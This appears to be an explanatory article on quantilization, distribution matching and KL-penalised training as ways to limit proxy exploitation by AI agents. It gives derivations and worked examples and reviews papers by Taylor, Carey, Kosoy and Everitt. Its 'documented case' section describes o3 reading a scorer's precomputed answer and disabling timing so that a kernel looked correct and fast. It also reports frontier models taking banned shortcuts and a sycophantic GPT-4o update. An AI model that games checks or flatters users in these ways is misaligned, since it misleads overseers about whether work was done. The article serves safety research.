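# Quantilization, distribution matching and impact penalties as alternatives to maximising agents

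## What goes wrong when an agent maximises a proxy

Quantilization, distribution matching and impact penalties are methods for limiting what an artificial agent does in pursuit of a score. Agents are usually designed to choose the action they expect to score highest. That works well if the score covers everything the designers care about, but they can seldom write such a score. An agent that maximises an imperfect score tends to find the cases where it is wrong. All three methods assume that scores will stay imperfect.

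Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical feedback called reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is the whole response, so the policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$ (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The policy's expected reward is the average reward of its possible responses, weighted by their probabilities.

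The *true objective* is what the designers want. The agent cannot observe it in full, so the designers supply a *proxy*, a reward that only approximates the true objective. For chatbots, the proxy is often a trained model. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a scoring model so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people will prefer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression. The model combines truthfulness, tone, safety and much else into one score, and a valid proof may get the same score as a fabricated one.

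A *hidden cost* is harm done by an action that the proxy does not count. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of early work on quantilization, gives the example of an agent that must win money on the stock market and whose goal contains nothing about market crashes. In the simplest model the true value of an action $a$ is its proxy score less its hidden cost:

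$$r^*(a) = \hat{r}(a) - c(a), \qquad c(a) \ge 0.$$

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses a more general version in which the missing term can also be positive, since a proxy may leave out benefits as well as harms.

### Why high scores contain error

If a score is partly merit and partly error, the top-ranked options tend to have a lot of both. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, so the coach gets better players than random selection would provide, but they will be worse than their height led the coach to expect. Statisticians call this shortfall the optimizer's curse.

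How much of a high score is real depends on the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as $M = G + \xi$, the goal plus an error, and work out the average goal among options whose proxy exceeds a high threshold $m$. If goal and error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error does, the average approaches

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Cov}(G,\xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\xi) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G,\xi)}\; m.$$

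Suppose a proxy score is the sum of the true goal and an independent error, and the goal has three times the variance of the error. Then, on average, three quarters of a very high score comes from the goal and the rest from error. Anyone who relies on the score will expect too much, but selecting harder for it still yields more of the goal.

Selecting harder on the proxy may stop helping if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that its extreme values are more common than any exponential decay would allow. A very high score is then far more likely to come from a huge error than from a very high value of the goal. In the example that Majka and El-Mhamdi solve, large errors also tend to accompany small values of the goal, and the average goal among the top scorers falls towards zero, its minimum, as the threshold rises. Without that link, when a heavy-tailed error is independent of a light-tailed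 goal, the average goal stays below its maximum however hard one selects, but selection does not drive it down to the minimum.

The general phenomenon bears the name of the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975, writing on monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it in the form that most people now know as *Goodhart's law*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Demski and Garrabrant list four mechanisms behind it:

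- Regressional: the proxy is merely noisy, as with the coach.
- Extremal: strong selection leads outside the range where proxy and goal went together, often with no warning at weaker levels of selection.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal were correlated, but raising the one does not raise the other. Carrying an umbrella does not bring rain.
- Adversarial: some other agent manipulates the proxy.

They expect regressional failures to appear first as optimisation gets stronger, followed roughly in order by causal, extremal and adversarial ones, so success against regressional noise is no evidence of success against the rest. Quantilization targets the extremal kind.

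### A documented case

*Proxy exploitation*, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, occurs when an agent scores well on the proxy in a way that does badly on the true objective. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents it in unusual detail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics processor. A scoring program timed the result and compared its output with a known correct answer. o3's code searched the running scorer for the answer that the scorer had already computed, and returned that answer. It also switched off the synchronisation step that the scorer needed to measure time. The kernel therefore appeared correct and almost infinitely fast, although it did none of the required computation.

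METR counted such exploits in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, including all 21 runs of one task. On HCAST, another of its task sets, it found them in 0.7% of runs. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the entire scoring function there.

o3 could recognise that its behaviour went against what the designers wanted. When METR asked whether its plan for the kernel followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, telling it not to cheat barely reduced how often it did. By contrast, an older, much-cited agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners had no notion of what a race was; it circled endlessly to hit the same boost and never finished. o3 earned no reward from METR's scores, so METR takes its behaviour as evidence of what earlier training had rewarded. Newer models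 cheat too. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, ran cyber tests on five leading models, and all five took banned shortcuts, as The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported. The institute counts as cheating any step outside a task's permitted scope or against its explicit rules.

o3's exploits were easy to spot, because the code described them. Other errors pass the checks as well. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the ratings probably amplified the shift, along with other changes that together weakened the main reward signal. The company's behavioural tests had generally looked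 good, and the users in a small trial had liked the model. A few expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and began to withdraw it three days later. User approval was part of both the training and the trial, so the trial was poorly placed to reveal what approval left out.

### Harmless at random, harmful at full strength

Unlike a maximiser, an agent that acts at random does not seek out a proxy's errors. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds a formal model on this difference. A robot run by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world to produce the images that score highest, and the result might look nothing like the world people live in. For rewards that depend only on outcomes, the paper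 gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable maximiser ends in catastrophe with virtually any proxy, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true objective. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and an agent whose capabilities are limited to the right degree does better than a random one.

The proof assumes that nearly all possible outcomes are worth very little and that the present state of the world is worth a good deal. A reader who doubts these assumptions can also doubt that catastrophe follows. The result about limitation is more useful here because it gives a reason to look for something between random action and full maximisation.

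Most such proposals need a *base policy*, which is trusted behaviour, such as a human's or a pretrained model's, that the method stays close to. For a single decision, it is called the *base distribution*. Trusting the base policy means believing that its errors are small on average, without needing to know where they are. A few actions may be terrible, as long as the base policy rarely takes them.

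Suppose an agent must choose one of 1,000 plans, all equally likely under the base distribution. Of these, 999 have proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and cause no hidden harm. The remaining plan is an exploit that scores 2 and causes 10,000 units of hidden harm.

| Choice | Chance of the exploit | Expected proxy score | Expected hidden cost | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the base distribution | 0.1% | about 0.5 | 10 | about −9.5 |
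| Highest proxy score | 100% | 2 | 10,000 | −9,998 |
| Best harmless plan | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The maximiser gains 1 point of proxy score over the best harmless plan but causes 10,000 points of harm. Choosing at random causes a thousand times less harm on average, but that average of 10 still far exceeds the average score of a half, so a designer would do better to leave the agent switched off, at a value of 0. The best harmless plan ranks second, and it is impossible to tell from the scores that the plan ranked first is different in kind.

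To say how far a policy has moved from the base policy, researchers most often use the *KL divergence*. It is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two policies give to what the first one does. For a policy $\pi$ and a base policy $\pi_0$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a divergence of 0. An agent that picks evenly from any 500 of the 1,000 plans gives each of them twice its base probability, so it stands at $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The maximiser gives one plan a thousand times its base probability and stands at $\ln 1000$, about 6.9 nats. So does an agent that always picks the best harmless plan, since the measure takes no account of what the plans do.

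Chatbot training already uses this quantity. Liu and colleagues explain that developers commonly maximise the learned reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model produced by earlier training on human-written answers. Without the KL term, the policy may drift far from the reference model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

### Three answers, and what they might promise

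One answer to the maximiser's failure is to sample from good trusted behaviour. A *q-quantilizer* ranks the actions in a base distribution by proxy score and picks at random from the best fraction $q$, which caps its expected hidden cost at a multiple of the base distribution's. *Distribution matching* trains a policy to reproduce a chosen target distribution of behaviour. The target can favour high scores, but the agent gains nothing by always choosing the highest-scoring behaviour. An *impact penalty* lowers the agent's reward for changing its surroundings or its future options. The change is usually measured against the *inaction baseline*, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. An agent with an impact penalty still maximises the proxy minus the penalty, so its safety depends on the penalty being large where the hidden cost is large. In the example, the agent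 would reject the exploit only if the exploit's penalty exceeded the best harmless plan's by more than 1 point.

Supporters of these methods claim guarantees for them, but "guarantee" can mean quite different things. A bound on expected harm limits the average hidden harm, either to a fixed number or to a multiple of the base policy's. The bound may be of little comfort if the base policy already does a lot of harm. In the example, a limit of ten times the hidden harm of random choice would be 100, for a gain of at most 2 points of score.

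Limiting expected hidden cost does not guarantee improvement on the base policy. An agent that took the exploit once in a thousand choices, and otherwise the plan that scores 0, would have the same expected hidden cost as random choice but do worse by half a point. Carey tested quantilizers trained on human demonstrations in three simulated control tasks with deliberately faulty proxies. They earned more true reward than the proxy maximisers in all three tasks, but somewhat less than plain imitation of the same demonstrations in two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task for which the theory gave a harm bound.

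A designer may also want to limit how often harm occurs. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) constrains the probability that an agent's total cost exceeds a threshold, whereas the more usual constraint applies to the expected total. A policy that costs 10 every time has the same expected cost as one that costs 10,000 once in a thousand times, but the difference matters for a power grid or a hospital. Because hidden costs are never negative, a bound of 10 on the expected cost also ensures that a cost of 10,000 occurs in at most one choice in a thousand. A limit on frequency, however, doesn't limit the size of a rare disaster. It also means little unless it specifies how many choices it covers. Random choice takes the exploit 0.1% of the time, but over 1,000 independent choices the chance of taking it at least once is 63%.

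## The case for sampling from the best fraction of trusted behaviour

In the 2016 paper *Quantilizers*, Jessica Taylor proposed the q-quantilizer, which samples from the best fraction $q$ of a base distribution. The base distribution might be the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Rank the possible actions by proxy score, highest first.
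2. Go down the list, adding up the actions' base probabilities, until the total reaches $q$.
3. Discard the rest and pick one of the remaining actions, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If $\pi_0(a)$ is the base probability of action $a$, the quantilizer takes each action above the cut-off with probability $Q_q(a) = \pi_0(a)/q$ and each action below it with probability 0. An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability. At $q = 1$ the agent imitates the base distribution. As $q$ shrinks, it becomes more like a maximiser restricted to actions with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

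Nobody can list every possible essay or computer program, so an agent would draw samples from the base distribution, score them and pick at random from the best few. Best-of-n, which keeps only the highest-scoring of $n$ samples, is an approximate quantilizer. On average it takes $1/q$ draws to find one action in the top fraction $q$. Sampling from the best millionth of human behaviour therefore takes about a million scored samples for each decision, unless the agent has a more efficient way to search.

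The table below shows the results of applying the procedure to the earlier example of 1,000 plans, one of which is an exploit. The last column shows the results if the exploit causes only 10 units of hidden harm instead of 10,000.

| Fraction $q$ | Chance of the exploit | Expected proxy score | Expected hidden cost | Expected true value | True value with the milder exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
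| 100% (random choice) | 0.1% | 0.50 | 10 | −9.5 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.96 | 100 | −99 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.10 | 1,000 | −999 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% (the maximiser) | 100% | 2.00 | 10,000 | −9,998 | −8.00 |

The chance of choosing the exploit depends only on $q$. If the exploit scored two million instead of 2, a 10% quantilizer would still choose it one time in a hundred. But with the original exploit, quantilizing makes matters worse, because random choice already does more harm than the task is worth. With the milder exploit, the average hidden harm from random choice falls to 0.01, and the 10% quantilizer does much better than both random choice and the maximiser.

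### Where the cap on harm comes from

Step 3 of the procedure scales up the surviving probabilities by a factor of $1/q$, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times likelier than it was. Multiplying each action's probability by its hidden cost $c(a)$ and adding up gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

A 10% quantilizer's expected hidden harm is therefore at most ten times that of its base distribution, and a 1% quantilizer's is at most a hundred times. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful, or how harmful they are. In the example, the expected harm equals the limit because the exploit has the top score. If the exploit scored 0.3, no quantilizer with $q$ below about 70% would choose it.

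The same inequality limits how often disasters happen. If every disastrous action has a cost of 1 and every other action has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of disaster. If the base distribution leads to disaster once in a million choices, a 1% quantilizer does so at most once in ten thousand.

Demski and Garrabrant compare this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains a single rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, even though the picker has no reason to trust any particular apple. Picking the best-looking apple would be riskier if rot improved an apple's looks.

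The proof requires that hidden costs are never negative. If the proxy can also omit benefits, large harms and large benefits may cancel out in the base distribution, so that its average looks harmless. Suppose half of all actions do 100 units of hidden harm and the other half do 100 units of hidden good, so the average hidden cost is zero. If the harmful half scores higher, a 50% quantilizer picks only harmful actions. Its expected hidden cost is then 100, although the formula gives an upper bound of twice the average, which is zero.

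This matters outside contrived examples because many ordinary actions might have large consequences, good or bad, through long chains of events that no one could foresee. A person who acts without foresight gets the good and the bad in equal measure, but an agent that selects among the same actions may keep most of the harm and lose the benefits that offset it. MIRI acknowledges Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

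### Why no other rule gives a better guarantee

Other rules could also keep an agent near its base distribution, but Taylor proved that none of them gets a higher expected proxy score while offering the same protection. In the proof, an adversary sees the agent's probabilities and then decides which actions carry the hidden cost.

Suppose a designer requires the agent's expected cost to be at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution $\pi_0$, whatever the hidden cost function is. If the agent takes some action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does, it violates this requirement when the entire cost falls on that action. So the agent must take each action $a$ with probability at most $\pi_0(a)/q$. The agent with the highest expected score under this cap is a quantilizer, which gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the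 second best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

By the same argument, the agent has to randomise. Carey points out that when actions vary continuously, as the movements of a robot arm do, each exact action has a base probability of zero. An agent that settles on one action then has no limit on its possible loss. This applies even if the agent picks the action with the best weighted sum of proxy reward and resemblance to human demonstrations. Many published methods for combining imitation with reinforcement learning use such a sum.

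Ranking actions by a flawed proxy has much the same effect as an adversary placing harm where agents are most likely to find it, even though nature is not an adversary. This is because actions with inflated scores rise to the top.

What remains is to choose $q$. If the base distribution's expected hidden cost is at most $k$, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected proxy score minus $k/q$. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the best fraction $q$ averages $1 - q/2$. The guaranteed value is then

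$$1 - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{k}{q},$$

which is highest at $q = \sqrt{2k}$, provided $k$ is below one half. For $k = 0.01$ the best choice is about 14%, with a guaranteed value of 0.86. Once $k$ reaches one half, no value of $q$ guarantees anything above zero, and the designer does better to leave the agent off.

In real tasks nobody knows $k$. Demski and Garrabrant regard this as a serious weakness, because lowering $q$ seems to improve performance right up to a possibly sudden failure. In the table, the expected proxy score keeps rising as $q$ falls, from 0.50 to 2.00, while the true value with the milder exploit rises from 0.49 to 0.86 and then collapses. A designer who watched only the proxy would keep lowering $q$. *MONA* (2025), a paper on another defence against reward hacking, also lists the difficulty of judging what is "good enough" as quantilization's shortcoming. If every high-scoring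 action is harmful, no choice of $q$ will fix the proxy.

Designers could also discard the very top of the ranking, where exploits tend to be. An answer in the forum thread *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* explains why Taylor's agent keeps it. The standard guarantee assumes only that the proxy is accurate on average across the base distribution. The adversary can respond to trimming by moving the harm to just below the cut, so trimming lowers the score without adding protection. Designers can do better by trimming if they have reason to believe that the proxy gets rapidly worse towards the top. In the example, removing the best 0.1% would have removed only the exploit, but the designer would have needed to know that in advance.

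### When the proxy misses benefits as well as harms

Carey's more general model, the *robust reward problem*, allows for both. The true reward is the proxy plus an implicit reward $I(a)$ that the agent never sees:

$$r^*(a) = \hat{r}(a) + I(a).$$

A hidden cost is a negative implicit reward. The agent has a distribution of human demonstrations, $\pi_0$, and Carey assumes that their average implicit reward is no worse than $-k$, because teachers may forget to mention something important but will still show it in what they do. The agent looks for the strategy with the best worst case over every implicit reward that fits this assumption. The best strategy depends on how good or bad implicit rewards can get.

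Suppose first that they can be arbitrarily bad but never better than some limit $b$. Then a quantilizer gives the best guarantee:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[r^*] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[\hat{r}] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,b.$$

When $b = 0$, this is Taylor's result. The final term accounts for hidden benefits. If $k = 0$, $b = 1$ and $q = 10\%$, the hidden loss can be as high as 9. This happens when the best-scoring tenth of the demonstrated actions carry a hidden harm of 9 and the other nine tenths carry a hidden benefit of 1. The hidden benefits and harms average to zero across the demonstrations, but the quantilizer samples only from the harmful tenth.

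If implicit rewards can instead be arbitrarily good but never worse than $-b$, quantilization loses its advantage. A maximiser can lose at most $b$ from them, so it guarantees the highest proxy score minus $b$. Imitation guarantees the demonstrations' average score minus $k$. Carey proved that the better of these two guarantees beats that of any compromise between the two methods, because an adversary can limit a compromise to at most a weighted average of the two guarantees.

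When implicit rewards have no limit in either direction, only imitation offers any guarantee. Every other strategy takes at least one action more often than the demonstrator and at least one less often. An adversary can attach an enormous harm to the first action and a matching benefit to the second, so the demonstrations still look adequate on average while the agent's expected loss can be arbitrarily large.

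A household robot scored on how much dust it removes probably belongs to the first case. It may break a vase or frighten the cat, but most of the good it could do is reflected in the score or the demonstrations. An agent that runs a company or a research programme looks more like the last case, because its everyday decisions can do great good as well as great harm in ways its proxy doesn't measure. Carey's results imply that its designer should stick to imitation, so the agent may work faster than the people it copies but won't make better decisions.

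### Many decisions in a row

The guarantee so far covers one decision, but useful agents make thousands. If an agent quantilizes each of $T$ decisions separately, each choice can become up to $1/q$ times as likely, so a particular sequence of choices can become up to $q^{-T}$ times as likely. With $q = 10\%$ and ten decisions, $q^{-T}$ is ten billion.

Taylor illustrated the danger with a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. Under the base distribution the two are equally likely. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. Each option makes up half the base distribution, so a 50% quantilizer always takes whichever scores higher. Its trades could therefore spell out any program, including a dangerous AI, whereas random trading would produce any particular program with a probability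 of one in $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. The set-up is far-fetched, but plenty of real harm also consists of steps that look ordinary one at a time, such as a fraud that may involve only emails and bank transfers.

One reply is to quantilize once, over whole sequences of choices or over whole policies. Any harm then becomes at most $1/q$ times likelier over the entire task. Suppose an agent plays two games and in each picks a number between 0 and 1, which is its score. The base distribution is uniform. If the agent quantilizes each game separately at 12.5%, both numbers always exceed 0.875. Under random play this happens once in 64 attempts on average, so a harm that occurs only when both numbers are that high becomes 64 times likelier. If the agent instead quantilizes the pair at 12.5%, it samples uniformly from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and no harm becomes more than eight times likelier.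 The average total score is then about 1.67, compared with 1.875 when the agent quantilizes each game separately.

The sacrifice is greater over long tasks. An agent might make 100 independent decisions, each with scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. Quantilizing each decision at 10% gains about 1.75 points per decision over the base policy, or 175 in all. Quantilizing the whole series at 10% gains only 17.5 points, a tenth as much, but reduces the worst-case factor from $10^{100}$ to 10. It also requires the agent to evaluate complete plans, which is much harder than evaluating next steps.

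Another reply is to assume that the hidden harms of different decisions add up, with no extra harm from combinations. Quantilizing each decision separately then causes at most $1/q$ times the base policy's total harm, however many decisions there are. This works for unrelated decisions, but in most tasks each action changes the situation for the next one.

Vanessa Kosoy dealt with that complication in 2018 under the name *quantilal control*. The setting is a finite Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and its next state depends only on its present state and action. Each state has a known reward and may have a hidden penalty, which is never negative. Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later moments counting for less. This is a version of the *occupancy measure*,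 which records how often a policy visits each state and, in its full form, takes each action there. If the base policy $\pi_0$ incurs an average hidden penalty of at most $\eta$, the policy with the best worst case is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim Z_\pi}[R(s)] \;-\; \eta\,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_{\pi_0}(s)}.$$

The second term contains the largest factor by which the agent increases the time spent in any state. If that factor is 5, the agent spends at most 5% of its time in a state where the base policy spends 1%, and its average hidden penalty is at most $5\eta$. The agent can therefore choose freely at each step as long as it doesn't spend much time in states that the base policy rarely visits.

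Kosoy proved that an algorithm can find such a policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation here. If the agent discounts the future by a constant factor at each step, it can choose its actions based on its current state alone, but it may have to randomise, which an ordinary optimal policy does not need to do.

These results assume that the agent always knows its state, how its actions change that state and how often the base policy visits each state. They also assume that the hidden penalty depends only on the current state. In the trading example, a designer could include the contents of the file in the state, and the method would guard against the dangerous program. But a file of a million bits has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible contents, far too many for any computer to handle one by one. If the designer leaves the file out, the harm depends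 on the history of trades and the guarantee no longer covers it.

### When the agent's reward signal is wrong

A designer may trust a quantilizer because it draws on human behaviour, or because they believe that exploits are rare. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) takes the second approach to agents whose observed reward is false in some states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

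They first proved that, without any assumption about which rewards might be false, no agent can do much about the problem. For all the robot can tell, the shower reading is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is false. They then assumed that at most $m$ of the $N$ states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that there are many good states. Even under these assumptions, an ordinary reinforcement learner can end up in a corrupt state permanently. A more careful agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can too, because it can't find out which states are corrupt.

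Their quantilising agent explores every state, picks one at random from all those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and "plentiful" means that at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the states have a reward of $\delta$ or more. At worst, $m$ of the eligible states are corrupt and worth nothing, so the average true reward is at least

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{m}{(1-\delta)N}\right).$$

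The best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{m/N}$, which guarantees the agent at least $(1-\sqrt{m/N})^2$. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, that is about 0.94 of a possible 1. In effect, the base distribution is uniform over states, and the only thing we have to trust is the count of corrupt states.

What the agent samples from matters a great deal. Everitt and colleagues describe a choice among many actions, of which one leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that randomises over actions almost always ends up in the corrupt state, while an agent that randomises over the two states has an even chance of reaching the good one. Sampling among high-scoring policies can fail for the same reason, since they may all use the same exploit in different ways. Everitt and colleagues worked out a version that samples among policies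 whose rewards come from different states, but they consider it impractical because of the data and computation it would need.

They tested the simple agent in a small grid world with one corrupt square, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and up to four goal squares worth 0.9 each. With four goals, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true reward of 0.009. The quantilising agents observed about the same average reward but earned a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With one goal, they earned only between 0.05 and 0.38, and the threshold that the formula recommends did worst. Most of the grid was empty squares worth 0.1, so good states were not plentiful. Results also varied widely between runs, as expected of an agent that picks one square and tends to stay there.

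In the boat race game CoastRunners, circling endlessly scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy. Everitt and colleagues therefore speculated that a quantilising agent would give up only about 20% of its observed reward to choose from a large range of winning strategies. An exploit that scored a hundred times as much as playing as intended would be no more likely to be chosen than one that scored 20% more, provided the agent sampled from a fixed top fraction of the base distribution instead of setting its threshold close to the top score.

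### Limiting only the risky part

Taylor also wanted to make quantilizers more useful without a matching increase in risk. As MIRI describes it, Taylor's *targeted-impact* quantilization requires the agent to have low impact only within a restricted domain that the designer specifies.

The proof of the cap suggests how this could work. Suppose an agent designs batteries, and any hidden harm depends only on the materials in them. Then only the probability of each choice of materials has to stay within $1/q$ times its base probability. For any given materials, the agent can search without limit for the best layout, and its expected hidden harm still can't exceed $1/q$ times the base distribution's. This guarantee depends on the designer being right about where harm comes from. If a layout can also make a battery catch fire, the cap doesn't limit that risk, because the agent is still maximising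 over layouts.

### Early experiments

The proxies in Carey's three control tasks each invited a different exploit.

In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. The maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going on to the finish line. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewarded forward lean, and the maximiser leaned forward and fell over. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score. The maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where a player can keep running up the score by nudging the table. Carey counted this as cheating, so the true objective subtracted a penalty for time spent between the bumpers.

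People supplied the trusted behaviour in 901 recorded attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by proxy reward, kept the best fraction and trained a neural network to imitate it. The fractions ranged from a half to a hundredth.

The quantilizers beat the maximisers throughout, but they clearly beat a network that imitated all the recordings only in Hopper at $q = 1\%$.

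The pattern doesn't match the theory very well. Video Pinball had a guarantee because its hidden reward had an upper limit. Hopper had no guarantee, but the human recordings with more forward lean tended to perform better, so selecting for lean meant copying better attempts. Sample size may also explain part of the pattern, since the best 1% of the Hopper recordings is about 38 attempts, compared with nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball. Carey notes that the theorems apply to an exact quantilizer of a known distribution, whereas these networks only approximated one from samples. The experiments are good evidence that copying people avoids exploits a maximiser would find, but much weaker evidence that quantilizing improves on copying.

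Tests on more capable systems have been slow to follow. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes Taylor's proposal among methods that limit how hard an agent optimises, reasoning that finding an exploit takes more optimisation than finding the intended behaviour. It reports that most of these methods remain untested in frontier systems. LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry, last edited in December 2024, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. More recently, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives conditions under which catastrophic outcomes remain possible even when researchers can enforce strong alignment tests, and suggests quantilizers as one alternative to agents that maximise.

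## The case for matching a target distribution

A quantilizer still maximises expected score within its cap, whereas distribution matching aims only to reproduce a chosen target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that distribution matching is the right way to think about training language models, and that developers were already doing it without saying so.

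### What pure maximisation does to a language model

If one response has a higher reward than every other, the policy with the highest expected reward always gives that response, because putting any probability on other responses lowers the average. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the policy uses only those. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this *distribution collapse*. For example, a model rewarded only for being inoffensive could get the maximum reward by repeating one bland sentence.

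Collapse is a different problem from proxy exploitation. Even if the reward were perfect and the model had found the best story ever written, few people would want a chatbot that told everyone the same story. Better exploration doesn't prevent collapse, because the optimal policy is itself collapsed. Korbak, Perez and Buckley list earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which reward maximisation produced symptoms of collapse, making text less fluent and more repetitive.

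They concede that someone who wants a translation may care only about the best one. But a full distribution over answers also indicates the model's uncertainty, and the single most likely output is often poor.

### Where the KL penalty leads

With the usual KL penalty, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$, the objective for a given prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

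A few lines of algebra give the policy that maximises it. First, put both sums under one logarithm, using the fact that $r(y)/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator looks like a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

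$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting $Z\,\pi^*(y)$ for the denominator gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the base policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

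An extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. A very large $\beta$ leaves the base policy almost unchanged. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy approaches a maximiser restricted to responses that the base policy can produce.

A real network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$ exactly. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) proved that the equivalence still holds in that case. Among the policies the network can represent, the one with the highest penalised reward also has the smallest KL divergence to $\pi^*$.

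### Reward as evidence

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales. The base policy is the prior, the evidence is that the response is acceptable, and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the probability that response $y$ is acceptable. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so this reading requires rewards of zero or less, but we can subtract a constant from every reward to achieve this without changing $\pi^*$.

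Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta = 1$. The base model writes text A 2% of the time and text B 1% of the time. A classifier gives A a 10% chance of being inoffensive and B an 80% chance. Multiplying the two probabilities for each text gives 0.2% for A and 0.8% for B, so the target makes B four times as likely as A. Training towards this target means matching the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

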